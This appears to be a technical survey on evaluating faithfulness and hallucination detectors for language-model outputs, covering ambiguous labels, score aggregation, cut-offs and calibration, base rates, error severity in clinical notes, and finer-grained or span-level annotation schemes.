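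If 9% of a benchmark's claims could reasonably be labeled either supported or unsupported, two equally good detectors can get noticeably different scores. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims, of which 90 are ambiguous, and two detectors each classify 819 of the 910 clear claims correctly. The lenient detector labels every ambiguous claim supported, and the strict one labels them all unsupported. If the annotators labeled 30 of the ambiguous claims supported and 60 unsupported, the lenient detector scores 84.9% and the strict one 87.9%. If they had instead labeled 60 supported and 30 unsupported, the lenient detector would lead by three points.

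More generally, let a be the share of ambiguous claims and q the share of those labelled supported. If the two detectors pass shares p₁ and p₂ of the ambiguous claims, regardless of the label, then

difference in accuracy = a × (p₁ − p₂) × (2q − 1)

The gap between two detectors is largest, nine points here, when one passes every ambiguous claim, the other passes none, and the annotators always chose the same label. If a coin toss decided each of those labels, neither detector would have an advantage on average, but their scores would still typically differ by about one point on 1,000 claims and two points on 200.

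Ambiguity also limits the highest score we can expect from a detector. If annotators labeled ambiguous claims by coin toss, a detector that judged every clear claim correctly would average 95.5%, because it would match only half of the ambiguous labels. A detector could score higher by learning how a particular benchmark's annotators tend to decide close cases, but that wouldn't help the museum if its own staff would decide them differently.

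## What is lost when a long response gets a single verdict?

A detector that scores each claim in a long response separately must turn those scores into one verdict. It first combines them into a score for the whole response, then compares that score with a cut-off to pass or flag the response. Both steps discard information, and changing how either is done can change the verdict even if every claim score stays the same. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat a benchmark result as describing a detector together with the rules that convert its output into a verdict.

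### Mean, minimum and share supported

Suppose a response makes ten claims, and the detector gives nine of them an entailment probability of 0.98 and the tenth 0.04, because nothing in the source supports it. The detector can combine these scores by taking their mean, as SummaC does, taking the lowest one, or calculating the share of claims that score above a cut-off, as in FActScore. *PrefixNLI* (2025) also uses the share, but of sentences instead of claims, and checks each sentence with MiniCheck. The table applies all three rules to this response and two others, with a cut-off of 0.5.

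| Response | Mean | Minimum | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine claims at 0.98, one at 0.04 | 0.886 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Ten claims at 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 100% |
| 49 claims at 0.98, one at 0.04 | 0.961 | 0.04 | 98% |

Only the minimum follows the definition of faithfulness, under which one unsupported claim makes the whole response unfaithful. The mean ranks the first response, which contains an invented claim, slightly above the second, in which every claim clears the cut-off. An invented claim also affects the mean less as responses get longer, and the same invention lowers the third response's score by only two hundredths of a point. The share of claims supported is easier to interpret, but a yes-or-no verdict also requires deciding how large a share is enough. Requiring 100% gives the same verdicts as the minimum.

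Taking the minimum claim score also causes a problem with length, because each added claim is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the detector passes each supported claim 97% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then flags 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, of faithful ten-claim responses. With 30 claims, about the length of the biographies in *FActScore*, it flags 60%. To keep false alarms at 5% for ten claims, it would have to pass each supported claim 99.5% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, because one confusing passage in the source can affect several claims. The true rate of false alarms would then be somewhat lower, but it would still rise with length.

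### Evidence on soft and hard aggregation

In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the mean of the sentence scores with the minimum, calling these soft and hard aggregation. Their NLI model, SentLI, was trained on five datasets of short texts. It scored each summary sentence against the article sentences that most strongly supported or contradicted it. Across the six datasets of the SummaC benchmark, balanced accuracy averaged 73.5% with hard aggregation and 73.3% with soft. Hard aggregation did better on four datasets and worse on two.

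Even this small difference may have another cause. Schuster and colleagues describe the soft rule as using the entailment probability minus the contradiction probability, and the hard rule as using the entailment probability alone. Two of the six datasets, the BBC summaries and the sentences that Kryściński and colleagues labelled, consist of single sentences, so the mean and the minimum are the same, but the two rules' results still differed by 1.5 and 2.8 points.

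The choice of score can matter far more than that. In *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) averaged sentence scores on the same benchmark and got 75.1% with entailment alone, but 69.0% with entailment minus contradiction. Using the whole article as the premise raised the 75.1% to 76.4%, while splitting the summary into units smaller than a sentence lowered it to 71.4%. No setting was best on every dataset. On one, the whole-article premise did less well when they measured correlation with human scores instead of balanced accuracy.

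*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* offers a cleaner comparison because it changed only the aggregation rule. Taking the mean produced the ROC AUC of 68.3 on HaluEval's summaries mentioned earlier, while taking the minimum lowered it to 63.3. The minimum had the higher F1, at 64.8 against 62.3, but this is weak evidence in its favor, because a detector that flagged every summary in this nearly balanced set would score about 67.

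Annotators who give one label to a whole summary may be averaging over its sentences rather than failing it for a single bad one. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested this by having five open language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then checking whether the benchmark's label followed the mean of those verdicts or the minimum. On a mixed set without CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the mean correlated better with the label for all five judges (0.24 against 0.19 for the largest). On two other sets it did so for three of the five. The mean also correlated better for all five on HaluEval, but this is weak evidence about annotators, because HaluEval's labels come from how its makers produced the summaries.

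Judging errors alone could create this pattern, since one mistaken flag takes the minimum to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and concluded that the judges' error rates were too low to explain it. They also found that in 40% of the mixed-set summaries labelled faithful, all five judges had flagged a sentence. A reviewer examined a sample from all four benchmarks and confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. A detector that averages sentence scores can therefore match such labels better than one that takes the minimum, as the definition requires.

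The mean does less well when people rate unsupported claims separately. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), annotators scored 51 summaries of clinical trials on several qualities. The mean entailment score had a rank correlation of only 0.304 with their overall faithfulness ratings, and NLI scores were least closely related to the ratings for unsupported claims. The paper attributes this to a weakness in NLI, but averaging probably contributes, because the other scores offset the low score of a single invented claim.

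### Where to put the cut-off

The best cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a response is unfaithful, A the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of missing an unfaithful response. Flagging the response has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and passing it has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > A / (A + M)

If a wrong answer about opening hours is four times as bad for a museum as an unnecessary check, the museum should flag any response with more than a 20% chance of being unfaithful. A hospital that considers a missed error 99 times as bad as a false alarm should flag any response with more than a 1% chance. A cut-off of 50% is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

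The rule needs *calibrated* probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define calibration as agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated detector gives 100 responses a 20% chance of being unfaithful, about 20 of them will be. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with *expected calibration error*. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Most benchmarks already contain the data needed to calculate it, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that few papers on language models report it.

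A detector can rank nearly every unfaithful response above the faithful ones, and so have a high ROC AUC, but still be poorly calibrated because its probabilities are all far too high or too low. *Just Ask Jev* reports that on a multi-turn version of RAGTruth, the decision model Jev had an ROC AUC of 97.6 but an F1 of only 52.2 at a cut-off of 0.5. Only 12 of the examples were positive, so both figures are rough, and a few false alarms were enough to lower the F1 this much. Jev's training aimed for calibrated decisions, and on two larger groups of benchmarks its calibration error was between 6.6 and 11.6 percentage points.

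Ordinary NLI models have had no such training. Schuster and colleagues warn that SentLI's scores are not calibrated, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. When they used it on long documents, raising the cut-off for entailment from 0.5 to 0.95, the best value, increased the F1 for entailed texts from 34.5 to 40.8. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested two NLI models on ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 annotations per pair, and found both severely overconfident. Corrections fitted to the majority label still left a calibration error of 10 to 12 points. Fitting them to all the annotators' votes worked much better, presumably because using the majority label means treating a 51–49 split as a certainty.

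Even if the claim scores were calibrated, their mean or minimum would not give the museum the probability it needs. If each of the ten claims in a response has a 98% chance of being supported, and the chances are independent, the response has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The mean and minimum are both 0.98, which suggests a risk of only 2%. The hospital should flag this response, and the museum should only just pass it.

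### Cut-offs that fail on new data

In practice, researchers usually skip the probabilities and choose the cut-off that works best on labelled examples. This can inflate the score if those examples are the test set. Glover and colleagues could not reproduce the published 72.1% for SummaC's untrained version. After corresponding with its developers, they reported that the cut-offs behind that figure had been tuned on the test set.

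A cut-off chosen properly on one dataset may still not suit the next, as the results for AlignScore showed earlier. The rate of false alarms that comes with catching a given share of errors also varies. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a detector that measures similarity of meaning, not entailment, and set it to catch 95% of hallucinations on each of several datasets. The detector wrongly flagged none of the faithful responses in a set with artificial errors, 87.7% of those in RAGTruth, and all of those in HaluEval. A 95% detection rate therefore means little without the rate of false alarms.

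Few studies have directly tested whether a faithfulness cut-off chosen on one dataset works on another, but a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, gives reason for caution. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested one detector on four models, using cut-offs meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts in a curated set. The same cut-offs flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users. The museum should therefore choose its cut-off using labelled responses to its own visitors' questions.

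### Rare errors and false alarms

Even a cut-off with stable error rates can produce mostly false alarms when unfaithful responses are rare, as with gpt-6-sol earlier. Suppose again that 5% of a model's responses are unfaithful, but that the detector is right 80% of the time on faithful and unfaithful responses alike. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags 40 of the 50 unfaithful ones and 190 of the 950 faithful ones. Only 40 of its 230 alarms, about 17%, are correct.

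*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula for this share of correct alarms, the precision:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of responses that are unfaithful, t is the share of unfaithful responses that the detector flags, and f is the share of faithful responses that it flags. Balanced accuracy and ROC AUC do not depend on π, so neither reveals the problem. Forgetting π when interpreting a flagged response is called the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the idea to work published in 1980.

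The same calculation works for a real detector. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on RAGTruth and tested on 2,700 responses. It caught 740 of the 943 unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 faithful ones. The table shows what its precision would be at the same error rates if unfaithful responses were more or less common.

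| Share of responses that are unfaithful | Precision if right 80% of the time on each class | Precision of the RAGTruth detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 89% |
| 35% (as in the RAGTruth test) | 68% | 81% |
| 5% | 17% | 29% |
| 1% | 4% | 7% |

The error rates would probably change. Unfaithful responses usually become rarer because a better model is writing them, and its remaining errors may be harder to catch. The real precision at 5% could then be even lower than 29%.

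Test sets tend to contain far more errors than that. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) list 50% of responses as hallucinated in HaluEval's question-answering set, 44.5% in the Dolly set, and 29.1% in RAGTruth's questions. The figure for their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, is 35%, partly because they selected questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the expected one. Selecting for errors is a sensible use of annotators' time, since a random sample with few errors reveals little about how well a detector catches them. But anyone who uses the precision or F1 from such a set to predict performance where errors are rarer will expect far too many of the detector's alarms to be correct.

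The true share of responses that contain hallucinations varies with the model and the task. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated in 4.4% of its responses to RAGTruth's questions and Llama-2-7B in 51.2%. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a field test of a Korean financial chatbot already in use, in which experts reviewed 2,265 responses and inspected some of the flagged ones in detail. From these, the researchers estimated that 21.9% of all responses contained hallucinations. At that rate, about half the alarms from the detector that is right 80% of the time would be correct.

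A detector with 17% precision is still useful for choosing which responses a person should check. In the example with 1,000 responses, someone who reads only the 230 flagged ones finds 40 of the 50 unfaithful responses. Among the 770 that pass, the share of unfaithful responses falls from 5% to 1.3%. But a system that automatically blocked every flagged response would withhold almost five faithful responses for each unfaithful one.

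### Equal verdicts, unequal harm

Suppose a model summarises the notes of two patients, and each summary makes ten claims. One summary lists a daily dose of 50 milligrams instead of the 5 in the notes. The other describes a patient's daughter as "devoted" when the notes record only that she visits. If the detector scores each of these errors 0.04 and every other claim 0.98, the two summaries have the same mean, minimum and share of supported claims, so they get the same verdict even though only the dosage error could kill someone.

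Clinicians graded such differences in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations between doctors and patients, following a series of different instructions. Two doctors checked each note sentence by sentence against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They called an error major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise.

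Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those (44%) were major. The major ones appeared most often in the part of the note that sets out the treatment plan. About 30% of all hallucinations were negations, which deny something clinically relevant.

A strict single verdict per note would have failed a large share of notes in which nearly every sentence was sound, and would have treated notes with only minor errors like those with major ones. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the errors had fallen at random, about 35% of notes would have contained at least one. The true figure was probably lower, because 54 of the hallucinations were in just 25 notes, all produced with the same set of instructions.

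Severity can also change which version of a system looks better. When Asgari and colleagues revised their original instructions, hallucinations increased slightly, but most were minor, and both major and minor omissions fell. Someone who counted only hallucinations would have rejected a change that probably made the notes safer. Across the study, the doctors found 286 major omissions, none of which an entailment test would have caught, and fewer than a third as many major hallucinations.

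The results come from one older model and a small set of transcripts that the researchers reused in most experiments. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, and the early instructions came from its product. They graded the harm an error could cause, not harm to actual patients. Other clinical tasks may have milder errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which covered 100 visits, individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Such assessments are rare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one had analysed risks to patients.

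The rule for choosing a cut-off can account for severity if the detector applies it to each claim. Suppose the hospital counts a false alarm as one unit of harm because it takes up a doctor's time, a missed unsupported adjective as one unit, and a missed wrong dose as 199. The hospital should then flag a claim about a dose when it has more than a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, and an adjective only when the chance is above 50%.

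## Do finer labels work better than yes or no?

A detector must report more than "supported" or "unsupported" to distinguish a wrong dose from an unsupported adjective. Researchers have tried several kinds of finer label, but most benchmarks still use only two labels.

*TRUE* gives three practical reasons for using yes-or-no labels. First, it pools eleven datasets whose original labels did not match. One had ratings from 1 to 5, the fact-checking sets had three labels, and BEGIN, a set of dialogue responses, had five. Few recorded types of error, so yes or no was the only label they could all share. Second, two labels suit a program that filters responses, since it can only keep or discard each one. Third, machine translation researchers turned to detailed error labels after years of progress had made coarse ones insufficient, and in 2022 models that write from a source seemed to be at an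 earlier stage.

The argument from timing is weaker now. Only 10.2% of the BBC summaries in *TRUE* were faithful, so counting failures was informative. About 1.5% of the sentences in GPT-4's clinical notes contained hallucinations, and at that rate a hospital needs to know which errors remain.

Pooling labels is still useful, but it can hide differences in what they mean. When *TRUE* converted BEGIN to two labels, it counted everything except entailment as inconsistent. That included generic replies, although *TRUE*'s definition of factual information excludes chit-chat. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also reduces a set of scientific claims to two labels, but there "hallucinated" covers only claims that the evidence contradicts. A detector could therefore do well on that set without learning to reject claims that the evidence neither supports nor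 contradicts.

Yes-or-no labels remain the usual starting point. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose first task is a yes-or-no verdict and whose second adds a choice among six possible correct answers. But a dataset with finer labels can serve both purposes, because researchers can merge the labels into yes or no later. If they start with a plain "no", they have to annotate the responses again to get finer labels.

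### Three labels, or eight

The obvious first step is to keep NLI's three labels, which separate claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't address. If the museum's page contradicts a claim about whether the museum opens on Mondays, it also contains the correct answer, whereas someone checking a claim about a café that the page doesn't mention has to look elsewhere.

Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*, using answers from Scopus AI, a research assistant sold by their employer, Elsevier. Each answer drew on up to 20 abstracts of scientific papers. The organisers extracted 4,592 claims and had a language model plant errors in 65% of them. Competitors then labelled each claim as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable. A harder version had eight labels. It divided contradictions into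 wrong names, wrong numbers, opposites, missing information and misinterpretations, and unverifiable claims by whether they were on the abstracts' topic.

One expert labelled every claim. For about half the claims, that label differed from an in-house detector's verdict, so a second expert labelled them independently and a third settled any disagreements. On this harder half, the first two experts agreed 55% of the time when choosing among three labels (kappa 0.297) and 44% of the time when choosing among eight (kappa 0.23).

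The experts disagreed mostly about the yes-or-no question of whether the abstracts entailed the claim. In 861 of their 1,108 disagreements, one expert thought the abstracts did and the other did not. Merging "contradicted" and "unverifiable" into one label raises raw agreement to 65% but leaves kappa at about 0.30, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is higher with two labels.

The best competitors scored a weighted F1 of 0.62 with three labels and 0.47 with eight. *Weighted F1* averages the F1 for each label, giving common labels more weight. These scores come from claims on which the first expert and the detector had disagreed, so they would probably be higher on ordinary claims. The winning team (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*) combined small NLI models further trained on the competition's data.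 *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025) likewise found that such a model beat prompting a large language model. Another team got better three-way verdicts by having a model choose one of the eight labels and then converting its choice to one of the three. Finer labels can therefore help a detector even if its users see only the coarse ones.

BEGIN moved from finer labels to coarser ones. Its first version kept entailment and contradiction and divided neutral into hallucination, off-topic and generic. For the final version, described in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) ran a pilot in which annotators tried to separate hallucinations, contradictions and off-topic responses. The boundaries proved too hard to define, so they merged all three into "not attributable". They kept "generic" for replies such as "Sorry, I'm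 not sure about this topic", because such replies are preferable to invented information. Three trained annotators then labelled each of about 12,000 responses using the three remaining labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7.

Dialogue doesn't seem to need finer labels than that. An invented fact misleads a reader whether or not it also contradicts the source, while a polite "I don't know" doesn't mislead the reader at all.

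### Marking the words at fault

An annotator can mark where an error is instead of naming it. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used for many of the detector scores in earlier sections, annotators marked 14,289 spans in 17,790 responses. They labeled each span as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle, which makes four types. In one example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30. The response gives 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures, and the annotators marked that phrase as an evident conflict. If a detector flagged only the response as a whole, a reader would have to find the error among several correct recommendations.

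Two annotators labeled each response, and their consistency was 91.8% for whole responses and 78.8% for spans. Annotators who agree that a response contains an error can still miss one of several errors or mark different words.

The corpus also marks unsupported content that may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues count these spans as hallucinations because models often get such details wrong, but researchers who don't consider them hallucinations can remove them. Another mark shows where the model treated an empty database field as "no". With these marks, researchers can apply several definitions of hallucination to the same dataset, which a single yes-or-no label wouldn't allow.

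One weakness of span labels is that two annotators can find the same error but mark different boundaries, which lowers their measured agreement. Researchers often compare spans by *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of characters that both spans contain divided by the number that either contains. If one annotator marks "has a café" in the museum response and another marks only "café", the spans share four characters out of ten, so the IoU is 0.4.

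*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by requiring each span to be minimal but complete. Experts checked its 4,000 Arabic answers for factual errors rather than against a supplied source. One answer correctly names the chapter of the Qur'an with two places for prostration, but puts the second at verse 29 instead of 77. The experts marked only "29". The intersection over union (IoU) between the experts' spans and the reviewers' was 0.83, though the reviewers could see the experts' spans before suggesting changes.

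### The share of readers who object

A majority vote reduces a three-to-two split among five readers to a plain "yes" or "no", but the SHROOM competition kept the split. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition, for which the organisers collected 4,000 short outputs from models that translated sentences, paraphrased them or wrote definitions. Five crowd workers judged whether each output contained only information that a reference text supported. Competitors had to predict the majority's verdict and give a probability of hallucination, which the organisers compared with the share of workers who had found unsupported information.

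The workers split three to two on about 30% of the outputs. The judgement of one such output depended on whether "cigarette" can mean anything rolled up to smoke or only tobacco. Some of these splits are probably due to chance, because five people are a small sample. If 80% of all readers would pass an output, five readers chosen at random would still split three to two about a quarter of the time. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they reviewed 200 of the judgements and could reconstruct a reason for every one.

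The best system predicted the majority label correctly for 84.7% of outputs. A system that got every clear case right and guessed at random on the split ones would score about 85%. The split cases therefore leave little room for improvement on a yes-or-no score. The best system wasn't necessarily guessing on them, since mistakes spread across all the outputs could give the same total.

The winner's probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.770 with the share of workers who objected. The organisers call this calibration, but it measures only whether the probabilities are in the right order. *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06* (Fallah, Gooran and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary NLI model's entailment score reached a correlation of 0.66 to 0.69, while two small language models asked to rate support reached at most 0.42.

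Entrants in the 2025 competition had to mark spans instead, in 14 languages. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, report a high ranking with an average IoU of only 0.531. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one model propose spans and three others vote on them to imitate the human annotators, and came first in Arabic and Basque. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes using several models in different roles for the same purpose, and calls for a labelling scheme that handles disagreement better and takes severity into account. For the 2026 competition, which covers models that describe images, Mickus (2026), in *Second Call for Participation*, invites entrants to classify spans by type as well as detect them.

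### Types of error

An overall score can hide the kinds of error that a detector misses. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, looked for such errors in answers about American companies' financial filings. For each of 454 questions, a language model tried to write nine wrong answers, each with a different type of error, such as a wrong name, number or date, an invented regulation or a flaw in reasoning. A verification step confirmed that 3,654 of these answers were hallucinations.

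The original detector correctly judged whether an answer was hallucinated 80.2% of the time, but it named the right type of hallucination only 44.7% of the time. It missed 6.8% of the wrong numbers and a far larger share of the reasoning errors, for which the paper gives two conflicting figures, 32% and 38%. A bank that saw only the overall score would not know that its detector was much weaker on reasoning than on numbers.

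Chen and colleagues then rewrote the instructions so that the detector first decided whether the answer was hallucinated and then chose a type. Accuracy rose to 95.6% on the first decision and 56.1% on the type. These figures make the detector look better than it is, partly because it could see the correct answer, which a detector in use would not have. Also, 89% of the test answers were hallucinated, so a program that flagged every answer would have been more accurate than the detector was with its original instructions.

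Part of the gain in naming types may also come from fixing an omission in the instructions. The original detector never correctly chose two of the nine types, "instruction drift" and "reasoning hallucination", probably because its instructions did not list them. It put 66% of the "reasoning hallucinations" under "unsupported inference". Even with the new instructions, the detector recognised only 9% of the cases of instruction drift. The list also includes "reasoning errors", which seems hard to distinguish from "reasoning hallucination" and "unsupported inference".

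*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) derived its error types from errors found in model responses. It covers models that reason step by step from supplied passages, and it labels each step instead of the final answer. A language model criticised a large sample of steps without being given a list of types, and found fault with more than 30,000. A program grouped similar criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into eight types. Four concern evidence, such as attaching a fact to the wrong person, and four concern inference, such as drawing a conclusion stronger than the passage allows.

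Human annotators then labelled 2,044 steps in 437 chains of reasoning, chosen because three model judges had disagreed about them. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. These chains would have passed a check of the final answer, but their reasoning would have misled a user who relied on it. Pham and colleagues also report that using step labels as a training signal improved both the models' answers and their reasoning.

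### Does agreement survive the extra labels?

Finer labels give annotators more ways to disagree. The table shows kappa for three of these datasets as the number of labels grows. The yes-or-no figure for SciHal comes from merging the experts' published counts.

| Dataset | Yes or no | Broad types | Finest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluTruthQA-4K | 0.92 | 0.86 (5 types) | 0.80 (22 types) |
| GRACE | 0.82 | None | 0.75 (8 types) |
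| SciHal, harder half | 0.30 | 0.30 (3 labels) | 0.23 (8 labels) |

Agreement falls each time the labels reach their finest level, but by 0.12 at most. It varies much more between datasets, partly because their annotation methods differ. The reviewers in HalluTruthQA-4K were checking an expert's labels, which makes agreement easier, while the SciHal experts worked independently on claims already known to be difficult. Kappa also treats every mismatch alike, so two people who call an error an "unsupported claim" and an "over-specific addition" count as disagreeing as much as two people who can't agree whether there is an error.

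Agreement drops more steeply among model judges. All three judges in GRACE agreed on whether a step was faithful for 79.2% of steps, and on the type of error for 62.1%.

The "benign" label from *FaithBench* did much worse. Tamber and colleagues asked FaithJudge to sort summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted. Of the 84 summaries that annotators called benign, it labeled only 10 benign, 51 consistent and 23 unwanted. They therefore use FaithJudge only for yes-or-no verdicts. The annotators also agreed with each other less when the middle labels were included, so FaithJudge may have had no stable boundary between the classes to learn.

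Experts can disagree about when a label applies even if the distinction it makes is real. On SciHal's harder claims, the first expert labelled 27 as having a wrong number, and the second chose the same label for 18 of them. The first expert labelled 105 as missing critical information, and the second agreed on 4. Two readers can check a number against the source, but they may reasonably differ about when an omission is serious enough to count as an error. Such omissions still mislead people, as with the museum visitor who never hears about Sunday booking, and they bother users. When Li and colleagues examined 136 pieces of feedback on Scopus AI, the most common complaint, at 34.6%, was that an answer missed the main concept.

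"Benign" is harder to define because it depends on the reader as well as the two texts. If a response adds "Joe" to the source's "President Biden", readers who already know his first name will barely notice, but others can't confirm it from the source. The overlapping types of faulty reasoning in the financial answers look more like distinctions imposed from outside. A model wrote each error to fit an assigned type, and checking that the error matches that type doesn't show that independent readers would sort the answers the same way.

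Using the share of readers who object avoids this problem because each reader still answers only yes or no. The repeated annotation of ChaosNLI also suggests that such shares are fairly stable. The drawback is that every response needs many readers. Labeling detailed types is also slow. Each SciHal claim took an average of seven minutes to label, or more than 500 hours for the whole set.

### What a user can do with each answer

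Yes or no is enough for a program that only blocks responses, as long as the labels behind it match what the user wants to block. The museum, for example, should make sure that "I don't know about that" counts as a pass. Error types are more useful to the people who maintain the detector, because they show what it tends to miss.

Correcting a response requires more detail. If the detector marks "open on Mondays" and reports a contradiction, a program can look up the conflicting sentence and write "closed on Mondays" instead. The source has no replacement for the claim about the café, so the program can only delete the claim or ask the museum. Exact boundaries matter when the program deletes text, because removing "café" alone would leave "It is closed on Mondays and has a". They matter much less when a person reads the highlighted text, because highlighting "café" alone would still draw attention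 to the claim.

Predicting what share of readers would object to a response can help decide which responses a person should review. The museum might block responses that nearly everyone would reject and send an employee those on which readers would disagree, such as "open six days a week". The employee's decision would give the museum a consistent policy for its visitors, though it would not settle what the phrase means in general.

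A detector can also show its evidence and let the user judge. *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents HaluMap, which uses an NLI model to link parts of a response to the parts of the source that entail or contradict them. It then adjusts those predictions using the relations within each text. HaluMap needs no training and beat other training-free NLI methods by five percentage points. A link to the source is easier to check than a prose explanation like those FaithLens writes. A visitor who sees "open on Mondays" beside "It is closed on Mondays" can spot the contradiction without an explanation. For the café, though, there is no source sentence to link to, so the visitor would have to read the whole source to confirm that the café isn't there, which is easy with two sentences but not with a thousand help pages.
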